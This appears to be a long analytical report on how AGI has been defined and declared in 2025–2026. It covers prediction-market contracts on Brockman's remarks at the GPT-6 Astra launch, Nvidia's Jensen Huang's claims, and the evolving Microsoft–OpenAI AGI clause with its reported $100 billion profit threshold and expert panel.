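OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, told reporters that Astra qualified as AGI, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). Brockman also left readers to decide for themselves. *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (Tech Trenches, 2026), a newsletter article, quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

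*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a fuller account from the technology site The New Stack. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might look back at Astra as the model that marked its arrival. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that no contract depended on the term any more, a reference to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and ended by telling the reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era."

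Altman had called the term poorly defined only days earlier, and in August 2025 he had told CNBC it was "not a super useful term". Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, noted that OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials. The model's results in those materials were strong but uneven, with scores of 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer and 41.4 percent on a test of automating multi-step workflows.

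Tech Trenches objects that OpenAI also published no score on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. The complaint is reasonable because GDPval comes closer than the company's other tests to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter. The newsletter concedes that a high score wouldn't have proved AGI and that a missing score doesn't disprove it. None of this matters to someone holding an announcement contract, because the payout depends on whether OpenAI says it has AGI, not on whether it does.

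### Do his words count?

Brockman's remarks have the best chance of producing a Yes resolution under Polymarket's contract. He is plainly an official representative, and he was speaking at the company's own event about its own model. The contract doesn't require a written or formal statement, and it doesn't exclude personal opinions. Several news organisations reported the remarks, one under a headline that he "says AGI has arrived", so a Yes holder could argue that there was a consensus of credible reporting.

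The case against is that Brockman was offering an opinion. He said "for me personally," which separates his view from the company's, and he invited the audience to make up its own mind, which people don't usually do when they announce something. When asked the question on which the contract depends, he didn't say yes. OpenAI's written materials, the clearest official information, don't contain the claim. A consensus of reporting doesn't make up for that, because the reporters agreed that he had given his personal view.

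"No" seems the better answer on Polymarket, mostly because of his reply to the direct question. But a voter could reasonably choose "Yes", and the system rewards voters for guessing how others will vote, so the result is hard to predict.

Kalshi's OpenAI contract requires OpenAI itself to make the announcement. If OpenAI's president speaks for the company at a company briefing, the statement "we're there" comes close to saying that OpenAI has attained AGI. But an administrator who checked with OpenAI would find that the president thinks AGI has arrived, the chief executive considers the term poorly defined, and the launch documents don't claim AGI. It would be hard to call that an announcement by OpenAI.

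The any-company contract gives the clearest No. Brockman would have had to state explicitly and officially that OpenAI had achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. "AGI era" isn't on Kalshi's list of excluded phrases, but it is just as evasive as "near-AGI" or "toward AGI". A Yes holder could point out that the *Washington Post*, one of Kalshi's accepted sources, reported that he had said Astra qualified. The report would be evidence of what he said, but it wouldn't make his remark official.

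If Brockman had answered the direct question with "Yes, OpenAI has achieved AGI", Polymarket's contract and Kalshi's OpenAI contract would almost certainly have paid, even though Astra would have been the same model. The any-company contract probably would have paid too.

The episode also suggests that companies may have little reason to formally declare AGI. Siegler argues that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI saw no downside in using it that way. Brockman got headlines without making a commitment that a regulator, court or customer could enforce. If other executives follow his example, contracts with strict wording could stay unpaid long after most people think AGI exists. Contracts with loose wording would pay sooner only if the people voting on the outcome treated a hint as an announcement.

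### Jensen Huang's claims

In an interview released on 22 March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, when an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang said "I think it's now" and "I think we've achieved AGI." He then qualified this, as Jacobs (2026) reports in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*. Huang pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company had to last. He imagined an AI agent creating an app that became an instant success and then faded, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

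"We've achieved AGI" uses one of the verbs that the any-company contract requires. But Huang seems to have meant the technology industry in general, since his examples were other people's agents, not an Nvidia product. He was also agreeing on a podcast that AI met Fridman's definition, which is hardly an official announcement. The contract was still trading in June, so either Kalshi opened it after the interview or its staff didn't count the remark.

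On 6 September, three days after the Astra launch, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he credited OpenAI's model and promised 400,000 more of the chips used to train and run AI. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

Huang's statement was more direct than anything Brockman had said, but it doesn't satisfy any of the three contracts. Huang doesn't represent OpenAI, so his statement can't count on Polymarket or for Kalshi's OpenAI contract. The any-company contract requires a company to say that it has achieved AGI itself, and Huang was congratulating someone else. He also sells chips to OpenAI, so he isn't a neutral judge.

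Investors did not seem to take Jensen Huang at his word when he declared that AGI had arrived. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) cites economists who argue that if AI were about to produce explosive growth, real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies that expect a boom want to borrow and build. This signal has an advantage over contracts that pay out on an announcement, because an executive can't trigger it just by making a statement. But central banks and government borrowing also move interest rates, and investors can be wrong about AI. Because the signal depends on expected growth, it would also miss an AGI that was slow to change the economy.

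### Where the contracts stand

Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket appears to have published a ruling on Brockman's remarks, and no record of a formal dispute over them has surfaced. The best available evidence is the headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived* (2026), published on 7 September, which mentions crypto bettors' views on what OpenAI would announce before 2027. This implies that Polymarket's contract was still open four days after the briefing. No reliable price from after the launch seems to be available for any of the three, so it isn't possible to say how much weight traders gave the remarks.

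An earlier version of Polymarket's contract had the same wording and a deadline at the end of 2025. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* shows No trading at 99.9 cents in the last recorded trades. The current version could be harder to resolve. Unless OpenAI makes a clearer statement first, somebody will have to propose a result after 31 December 2026, and if they propose No, a Yes holder may dispute it using a recording of Brockman's briefing. Holders of UMA tokens would then have to vote on whether the personal opinion of OpenAI's president counts as a company announcement.

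## The Microsoft–OpenAI contract and the $100 billion profit figure

For nearly seven years, an official declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have cut Microsoft off from the technology it most wanted. This would have happened under the AGI clause, the terms of the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement that changed the companies' rights and payments once OpenAI reached AGI. Microsoft had a strong reason to care about the wording of the criterion, because it had put about $13 billion into OpenAI by early 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

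### A licence that stopped at AGI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, with $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) explained in its announcement that it needed the money for computing power and did not want to become a product company, so it planned to pay for its research by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, who wrote the announcement, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. Microsoft would get no rights to AGI itself.

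The announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and more fields than any one person, like a tool combining "the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". The 36-page contract, which became public in 2026 as an exhibit in a lawsuit, set a lower bar. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

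The contract uses the Charter's definition with one small change, from "systems" to "a system", so a collection of specialised products would not qualify. Otherwise, it has all the gaps in the Charter's definition.

Microsoft and OpenAI did agree that OpenAI's nonprofit board would determine when the company had attained AGI. VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide ‘when we’ve attained AGI’* quotes OpenAI as saying that such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". A forecaster would find this odd, because it let one party to the bet resolve it. The defence is that the board had a duty to OpenAI's mission and not to its investors. *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’* explains that the clause existed to prevent OpenAI's technology from concentrating too much power in one giant company, so it would have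 been strange to let that company decide when the clause applied.

### What a declaration was worth

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. Willison describes the clause as voiding Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology altogether. OpenAI describes a narrower clause that excluded the AGI system from the licence, which implies that Microsoft could keep using older models. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, a source told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not. If that account were complete, the clause would have threatened little before 2030, and it would be hard to explain why Microsoft spent much of 2025 trying to remove it.

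An early declaration would have let OpenAI keep its best model to itself or sell it through Microsoft's competitors. OpenAI might also have stopped sharing the revenue from that model, if the "other commercial terms" included the 20 percent of revenue that it paid Microsoft. That share would be $4 billion a year on a system that brought in $20 billion a year.

Microsoft benefited from each year without an AGI declaration, partly because the contract also limited what it could build. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the deal barred the company from its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train. The ban ran until 2030, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. An early declaration could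 therefore have left Microsoft without OpenAI's new model or permission to develop a substitute.

OpenAI also had reasons to wait. It depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and an unconvincing declaration would have invited a lawsuit. Someone outside both companies was the first to ask a court whether OpenAI had built AGI.

### Musk asks a court to decide

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it before falling out with the other founders. In *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), filed in San Francisco on 29 February 2024, he alleged that OpenAI had broken a founding agreement to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity. He also claimed that GPT-4 "is an AGI algorithm" and therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence. He asked the court to find this, and to make a similar finding about an unreleased model known as Q*.

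Musk's evidence that GPT-4 was AGI consisted mostly of exam results. It scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on the verbal section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and got 77 percent on an advanced sommelier exam. He also cited Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI. Their remark is more credible because Microsoft had a commercial interest in GPT-4 not being considered AGI, but the word "incomplete" weakens it as proof that AGI has arrived.

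The complaint also used a definition of AGI that was easier to meet than the contract's. It described AGI as a machine with intelligence "for a wide variety of tasks like a human", which GPT-4 arguably was. But although GPT-4 could pass a bar exam, it could not run a client's case for a week without help, let alone outperform people at most economically valuable work, as the contract required. A judge who applied the contract's definition would almost certainly have ruled against Musk on this point.

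Musk had a better argument about who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. He accepted that the decision belonged to the board, but he alleged that the board was no longer independent. It had fired Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The complaint alleged that Altman chose their replacements with Microsoft's approval and that the new directors knew too little about AI to make the decision.

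That worry is serious for any contract that lets one party appoint the resolver. But the bias Musk alleged required OpenAI's leaders to act in Microsoft's interest, since otherwise they would have wanted to declare AGI early. By 2025 the two companies were fighting over this clause, which makes it hard to believe that Microsoft controlled the board's view of AGI.

No judge ruled on this. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024 and sued again in federal court that August. His new complaint, part of which appears in HackerNoon's *OpenAI Sued by Elon Musk for Violating Non-Profit Charter*, alleged that OpenAI had "reached the threshold of AGI" and gave GPT-4 as its example. OpenAI's response, *Counterclaims* (2025), called GPT-4 a breakthrough on the path to AGI, which implies that OpenAI had not yet reached AGI.

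By the time of the trial in spring 2026, the case was about whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that it was not a technical case and stopped both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail. The Information wrote that AGI was ever-present in the courtroom but "eluded direct discussion".

On 18 May, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted their verdict and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). They deliberated for less than two hours. The legal deadlines were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. Musk complained that nobody had ruled on the substance and announced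 an appeal. Even if he wins it, a court is unlikely to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI, because the trial did not address that question. The lawsuit mattered to this subject mainly because it made the 2019 contract public.

### What The Information reported

In December 2024, The Information reported that an undisclosed agreement from the previous year had redefined AGI in terms of profits. In the passage that Willison quotes, AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim, which came to about $100 billion. The Information cited documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors, so it was relying on OpenAI's description of the agreement and not necessarily on the agreement itself.

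The figure spread quickly, and its conditions changed on the way:

- Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone* (2024) described AGI as "systems generating $100 billion in profits". It left out the word "ability", so that a forecast became money already earned.
- Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*, written without access to the original article, assumed that the figure meant annual profits.
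- Outlook Business' *Microsoft Talks Deeper Tech Collaboration as OpenAI Eyes Google, Oracle Backing* wrote of "$100 billion in cumulative investor profits", and treated it as an alternative to reaching "contractual AGI".

The reported wording refers to total profits, so it doesn't support calling the figure "annual". It is less clear whether the profit test replaced the 2019 definition or was added to it. "Only when" normally introduces a necessary condition, and The Decoder read it that way, reporting that AGI had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also be able to produce the returns.

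In June 2025, The Information gave a different account of the 2023 deal, reporting that the companies had added a definition of "Sufficient AGI" to the original clause. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits owed to investors, even if it had not yet earned them. For Microsoft, that maximum was $92 billion at the time. Microsoft had to approve the board's method for making this determination.

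In this version, the ability to earn the profit appears to be enough by itself to end Microsoft's exclusivity, while the older definition governs access to AGI. In the December version, that ability is a requirement for AGI. Both versions may summarize one long clause, and the text of the 2023 agreement does not appear to be public. Outsiders therefore don't know how many years of profit would count, which costs OpenAI would subtract or who would settle a dispute over the method.

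Microsoft planning documents from early 2023, disclosed in court in May 2026, set a target return of $92 billion, Bloomberg Law reported. This is good evidence that the number was real, but it doesn't show how the contract connected the number to AGI.

### Where the number came from

The $100 billion figure makes more sense as a limit on investors' returns than as a measure of intelligence. When OpenAI began taking outside money in 2019, it promised to cap investors' returns at a fixed multiple of their investment and give the rest to the nonprofit. Fortune reported that the cap for the first backers was 100 times their investment, so one who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

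Microsoft's multiple was much lower, at roughly seven times its investment ($92 billion on about $13 billion). If the "about $100 billion" is the total for all early investors and $92 billion of it belonged to Microsoft, the others had around $8 billion, which at 100 times is the return on only $80 million. The rounding makes this very approximate, but the $100 billion threshold appears to have been mostly Microsoft's cap.

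A threshold built this way rises when investors put in more money, which a definition of AGI should not do. The Decoder notes that Microsoft's figure was higher by 2025 than in 2023. If Microsoft had invested another $10 billion at the same multiple, its cap would have risen by about $70 billion, and a system that had qualified as AGI the day before might no longer qualify.

### Three readings of $100 billion

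An example with invented profits shows how the press versions differ. Suppose that OpenAI makes its first annual profit in 2029, as it expected in late 2024, and that profits then grow. Suppose also that early investors take half of each year's profit, close to the 49 percent share that Tom's Hardware reports for Microsoft, until they have collected $100 billion.

| | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 |
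|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit for the year | $10B | $30B | $60B | $80B | $90B | $100B |
| Collected by early investors so far | $5B | $20B | $50B | $90B | $100B | $100B |

In this example, AGI arrives in 2033 if it means that investors have received their $100 billion, and in 2034 if it means $100 billion of profit in a single year. By 2033 OpenAI has earned $270 billion in total, because investors receive only half of each year's profit. The two dates are close only because profits keep growing. If profits levelled off at $40 billion a year, investors would receive their $100 billion in five years, but annual profit would never reach $100 billion.

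The reported wording requires only systems able to produce the profits. The board could judge this from a forecast before the first dividend is paid, and the result would depend heavily on the forecast's assumptions.

OpenAI's projected revenue for 2024 was $4 billion, according to Slashdot. In September 2026, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. In December 2024 the company was operating at a loss and expected to keep doing so until 2029, according to The Decoder. Sales have multiplied since then, but OpenAI has also committed to very large spending on data centres, so higher sales don't by themselves mean that profits are closer.

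Suppose, generously, that a fifth of the $70 billion were profit. That would be $14 billion a year, of which early investors would get $7 billion. Over ten years, they would collect $70 billion with no profit growth, $88 billion with 5 percent annual growth, and $112 billion with 10 percent. The same models would therefore meet the $100 billion threshold for AGI only in the third case.

The choice of period matters as much as the growth rate. With no growth, investors would collect $100 billion after about 14 years, so the threshold would be met using a 15-year period but not a ten-year one. With no time limit, almost any durable, profitable product would eventually qualify. Microsoft's right to approve the method therefore mattered a great deal, because it could in effect reject any formula that was about to end its exclusive rights.

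### A passing advertisement and a failing genius

Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, but nobody thinks its search engine is AGI. Suppose OpenAI built a chatbot that was no better than today's at most work but extremely good at choosing which adverts to show. If it made as much profit as Alphabet, it would meet the annual reading in its first year, investors would have their $100 billion within two years, and it would also meet a reading based on the ability to generate the money.

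This advertising product would pass if the ability to generate enough profit were the only test, as the reports on "Sufficient AGI" suggest. It would fail if the 2019 definition also applied, because selling adverts is not most economically valuable work. The two reports therefore conflict on whether a narrow product could have triggered the clause.

A more capable system could fail on either account. For example, OpenAI could build a system that does the work of accountants, engineers and lawyers better than they do, while three other companies sell systems just as good. Competition could then push the price down to the cost of running the computers, so that customers pay a total of $200 billion a year for work that used to cost $3 trillion in wages. Customers would keep nearly all of the benefit, and OpenAI would make no profit. Most people would call the system AGI, and it would easily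 satisfy the 2019 wording.

OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the system has the ability to generate the profits even if competitors currently prevent it from doing so. The argument has some merit, because "ability" has to mean something other than actual profits. But the board would then have to estimate what customers would pay in a market without those competitors, and Microsoft would have to approve the estimate.

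The main criticism of the profit-based definition is that profit measures how much of a product's value the seller keeps, which depends on competitors, patents, electricity prices and customer habits as well as on what the AI can do. This criticism is right but incomplete. Thurrott ridiculed the definition on similar grounds, and many Slashdot commenters accused the companies of redefining AGI because they couldn't build it.

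### The case for the definition

The companies needed a rule for when Microsoft should lose something valuable, not a general definition of AGI. Microsoft's obvious concern was losing it before earning a return, and delaying the loss until the full return was within reach addressed that concern. One Slashdot reader argued that the companies needed some agreed definition for a legal contract, and that Microsoft cared about its $100 billion, not what anyone called it.

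A profit threshold also has practical advantages over the proxies on Metaculus and Polymarket. Accountants can audit payments, and no committee has to decide whether it was fooled. OpenAI could not have met the threshold by issuing a press release, as it could with a contract that resolves on an announcement. It also could not have easily trained a model to meet the threshold, as a developer can with a fixed exam. A hundred billion dollars of profit is hard to fake, and a company that had earned that much from AI would very likely have changed a good deal of the economy.

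Most of these advantages, however, belong to a rule about profits that investors have already received. The reported wording was about the ability to generate profits, and nobody can audit an ability. The requirement that Microsoft approve the method made an early declaration difficult, and it would have been just as effective with any other definition.

A commenter in the Slashdot thread also objected to the stricter version, saying that OpenAI could hold down its profits by spending more on hardware and acquisitions, and so postpone AGI for as long as it liked. This is possible, since a growing company can nearly always find something to buy. But OpenAI stood to gain from reaching the threshold, so it had little reason to do this deliberately. The more likely problem is that ordinary expansion would have had the same effect, since a laboratory that spends every dollar on the next model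 might build AGI years before it reports a large profit.

### The dispute of 2025

The AGI clause became urgent in 2025 because OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm ahead of a possible stock market listing and needed Microsoft's approval. Microsoft wanted the clause removed in return, and OpenAI had refused, according to Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025). Microsoft also wanted to keep its rights to OpenAI's technology beyond 2030, while OpenAI wanted to pay Microsoft a smaller share of revenue.

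Each chief executive's view of AGI suited his company's side of the contract. Altman suggested that AGI was close. Microsoft's Satya Nadella called such claims "AGI hype" and argued that the real test would be whether the world economy grew by 10 percent a year, about three times its usual rate, The Decoder reports.

One advantage of Nadella's test is that neither company could meet it by declaration or clever accounting. However, it wouldn't show whose system was responsible for the growth. Growth might also take many years to respond even to a machine that could do everything, so using the test to decide when Microsoft's rights ended would have strongly favoured Microsoft.

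Meanwhile, OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed forcing the issue. According to Futurism, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources, they considered declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent that was better than an advanced human programmer. They had two routes, and neither was easy:

- The board could declare AGI under the 2019 wording without asking Microsoft. But programmers are a small share of the workforce, and a system that outperformed all of them would still be far from outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft could have made that argument in court using OpenAI's own definition.
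- The board could declare "Sufficient AGI". A brilliant coding agent might well be able to generate $92 billion, since companies spend a great deal on software. But Microsoft would first have had to accept the method of calculation, and it had no reason to hurry.

The discussions may have been only talk, or a way to pressure Microsoft. They were still a plausible threat, because a declaration of AGI would have made Microsoft's rights uncertain even if a court later overturned it. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argued that the agreement's opacity and the sums at stake made it "almost inevitable" that a theoretical debate would turn into a contractual dispute. That prediction was partly right, since the companies did fight over the clause, but they settled the matter in negotiations and no judge or arbitrator had to interpret it.

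One idea under discussion was to replace AGI in the contract with artificial superintelligence, a machine well beyond human ability. This would have given Microsoft more time before the threshold was reached, but the new term was also undefined.

The restructuring also created a problem for the profit definition, which depended on the maximum that investors could collect. If OpenAI lifted the caps to become a more conventional company, the board would have no maximum to compare its forecast with. The companies would have had to renegotiate the definition even if they had agreed about everything else. They did so in October 2025, when they gave an independent expert panel the job of verifying any AGI declaration. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technological progress.

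## How the Microsoft–OpenAI contract dropped AGI

On 28 October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement that ended the OpenAI board's power to decide alone that AGI had arrived. According to OpenAI's summary of the terms (OpenAI, 2025), the company would still make the declaration, but "an independent expert panel" would have to verify it. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, called the panel a win for Microsoft, which had reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI early based on one impressive model.

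### What the panel's verdict would have changed

The verdict mattered less than a declaration would have under the old clause, because Microsoft's most valuable right, its licence to OpenAI's models and products, now had a fixed end date of 2032. The licence also now covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The table compares these terms with the ones that replaced them six months later.

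| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence | Until AGI | Ended |
| Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as the only host of OpenAI's API (the interface through which other software uses its models) | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
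| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Limits on computing power if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to build AGI | Until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |

The revenue share was the largest sum that still depended on the panel. At OpenAI's reported sales of about $70 billion a year, Microsoft's 20 percent would come to $14 billion, so OpenAI had a strong financial reason to want a Yes from the panel. The companies also agreed to spread the payments over a longer period, but did not explain whether a verdict would cancel money OpenAI already owed.

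The rule on research methods gave OpenAI another advantage. The companies counted models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as research, so Microsoft's rights to them would end once the panel accepted that OpenAI had built AGI. If the panel accepted a 2028 system as AGI and OpenAI sold it to the public, Microsoft could use it through 2032. But if OpenAI kept the system in-house to design better models, which might be its most valuable use, Microsoft would apparently lose access at once.

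The summary is also unclear about when AGI counts as having arrived. Exclusivity lasted "until" AGI, the computing limits until OpenAI declared it, and the revenue share until the panel verified it. If OpenAI had declared AGI in March and the panel had agreed in September, the limits would have ended in March and the payments in September, while exclusivity could have ended in either month. Even if the panel had rejected the declaration, the limits might still have ended. The full contract may deal with this, but the companies have not published it.

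### A panel without published rules

TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* asked who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members and how they would decide. The companies' published statements don't answer any of these questions. They leave out:

- the members, and whether someone with ties to either company or to a competitor could serve;
- who appoints them, and what happens if the companies disagree about a name;
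- the standard, meaning both the definition of AGI and the evidence that would satisfy it;
- the vote needed, and whether the losing side could appeal.

The voting rule alone could decide the outcome. If each member of a five-person panel had a 60 percent chance of accepting OpenAI's claim and judged independently, the panel would accept it 68 percent of the time under a simple majority rule but only 8 percent of the time if the vote had to be unanimous. Real experts would see the same evidence and talk to one another, which would narrow the gap, but it would still be large. A lawyer negotiating for Microsoft would have cared about this rule at least as much as about the wording of the definition.

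How the panel's members are appointed matters for similar reasons. Members with nothing to gain would be hard to find, because many of the people best qualified to judge a leading AI model work for an AI company, advise one or own shares in one. If each company had picked one member and those two had chosen a third, as in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, the third would probably have cast the deciding vote.

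TechRadar also claimed that the deal made AGI a formal, technical milestone, which a system would meet by thinking across domains, learning independently and reasoning at least as well as a person. None of this appears in the companies' summary. Nolan described OpenAI's public definition as covering most economically valuable cognitive tasks, but the Charter's definition doesn't include the word "cognitive". A panel using Nolan's version could ignore nursing and bricklaying, but the Charter's definition would require it to decide how much they count.

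The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* criticised the chief executives for tying billions of dollars to a term that they had played down in public. It also noted that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted to build an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and planned to "define what that means" then. The criticism is a little unfair, because the companies had inherited the clause from 2019, and a panel was a reasonable way to handle a term that neither of them trusted. But it identifies the panel's main problem, which is that its members would have had to apply a definition that the contract's signatories no longer defended.

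### What was left of the profit figure?

On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had not changed the contract's definition of AGI or the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it (OpenAI, 2026). The statement did not include the definition.

The statement also doesn't show whether the profit definition, which tied AGI to about $100 billion of returns for early investors, was still in force. The companies said nothing had changed since October 2025, which would be true even if they had removed that definition in October.

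There is good reason to think the companies had removed or rewritten the definition, because it depended on the caps on investors' returns. The October 2025 restructuring gave investors ordinary shares, which have no maximum return. Microsoft's stake became about 27 percent of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion. In a 2023 joke that Willison quotes, the columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI building a benign superintelligence, paying investors their capped return and saying "bye". After the restructuring, OpenAI couldn't do that, because Microsoft would still own its shares.

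The contract's text isn't public, so the following is inference. If the old definition was a formula based on the caps, it either lapsed or needed a replacement. If the contract named a dollar amount, such as $92 billion or $100 billion, that amount could have survived, but it would no longer have matched anything investors were owed. The companies could also have kept the old caps solely for use in the definition.

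The companies probably dropped the profit test when they added the panel of AI experts, who would be an odd choice to review a profit forecast. That would probably have left a definition close to the 2019 wording about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. But the panel could have hired accountants to review the forecast, and the companies may have kept more of the old terms than outsiders would expect.

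### Amazon's hidden milestone

The joint statement came out the day Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Two days earlier, The Information had reported that $35 billion of this could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching an AGI milestone. The companies were still negotiating, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Standard's *Amazon's US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*.

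Amazon's regulatory filings confirm the part about the listing. According to GeekWire's *Filings*, Amazon could buy the remaining $35 billion of shares at any time, but would have to buy them after a stock market listing or a "Mandatory Funding Event". The filing redacts the definition of the second event, which would give Amazon five business days to pay.

Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," and GeekWire took this as a sign that the hidden event wasn't AGI. The remark is weaker evidence than it looks because it was about deals that AGI would end, and The Information had described a payment that AGI would trigger.

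Later events make an AGI milestone seem less likely but don't rule it out. *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, with no date set. By the end of July, Amazon had paid the full amount, and OpenAI still wasn't a public company. Amazon gave no reason for paying, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*.

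If AGI had triggered the payment, the two companies would have had to agree that it had arrived weeks before OpenAI launched Astra, when OpenAI wasn't publicly claiming this. It seems more likely that Amazon chose to buy early or that the undisclosed event was something more ordinary. The AGI condition remains unconfirmed, so the deal isn't good evidence that companies still write AGI into new contracts.

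### April 2026: dates replace the definition

On 27 April 2026, the companies amended their agreement again. The text OpenAI (2026) published doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

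Journalists read that last phrase as the end of the AGI clause, with varying confidence. Willison qualified this reading with "as far as I can tell", and Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) called the phrase an apparent reference to the clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported without qualification that the clause was gone. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, also took the phrase to mean that the condition was gone.

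The phrase applies only to the revenue share. The stronger evidence is that, after the amendment, a finding of AGI would change almost nothing in the contract. A panel verdict could no longer end Microsoft's exclusivity, which had already ended, or stop payments that no longer depended on technology.

The main term left unclear is Microsoft's access to research methods, which under the October terms lasted until a verdict or through 2030. The companies didn't mention it in April, nor did they mention the limits on Microsoft's computing power. The panel could therefore still exist on paper for these smaller matters. Brockman said in September that no contract depended on AGI any more, which suggests that the panel no longer exists. He was in a position to know, but he was speaking off the cuff at a launch.

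### What each side gained

Microsoft gained payments that OpenAI could not end by declaring AGI, and no longer risked an unfavourable panel verdict. OpenAI gained a cap on its payments, which The Information reported in May 2026 to be $38 billion. The Standard carried the report, which Reuters could not verify, in *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at US$38 billion*, and noted that a cap could help OpenAI's pitch to investors before a listing. Investors can account for a capped total much more easily than for a fifth of all revenue until an unnamed panel reaches a verdict.

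If the cap is real and counts payments from April 2026, it may matter more than the 2030 date. At $14 billion a year, OpenAI would reach the $38 billion cap around the start of 2029, or sooner if its sales grow.

Fear of an AGI verdict probably explains only part of Microsoft's willingness to accept the cap. AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* gives an estimate that the cap will save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030, which implies that it would otherwise have paid about $135 billion. If Microsoft had to choose between a certain $38 billion and a gamble that paid $135 billion, or nothing if the panel verified AGI immediately, the certain payment would be the better choice only if Microsoft put the chance of that verdict above 72 percent.

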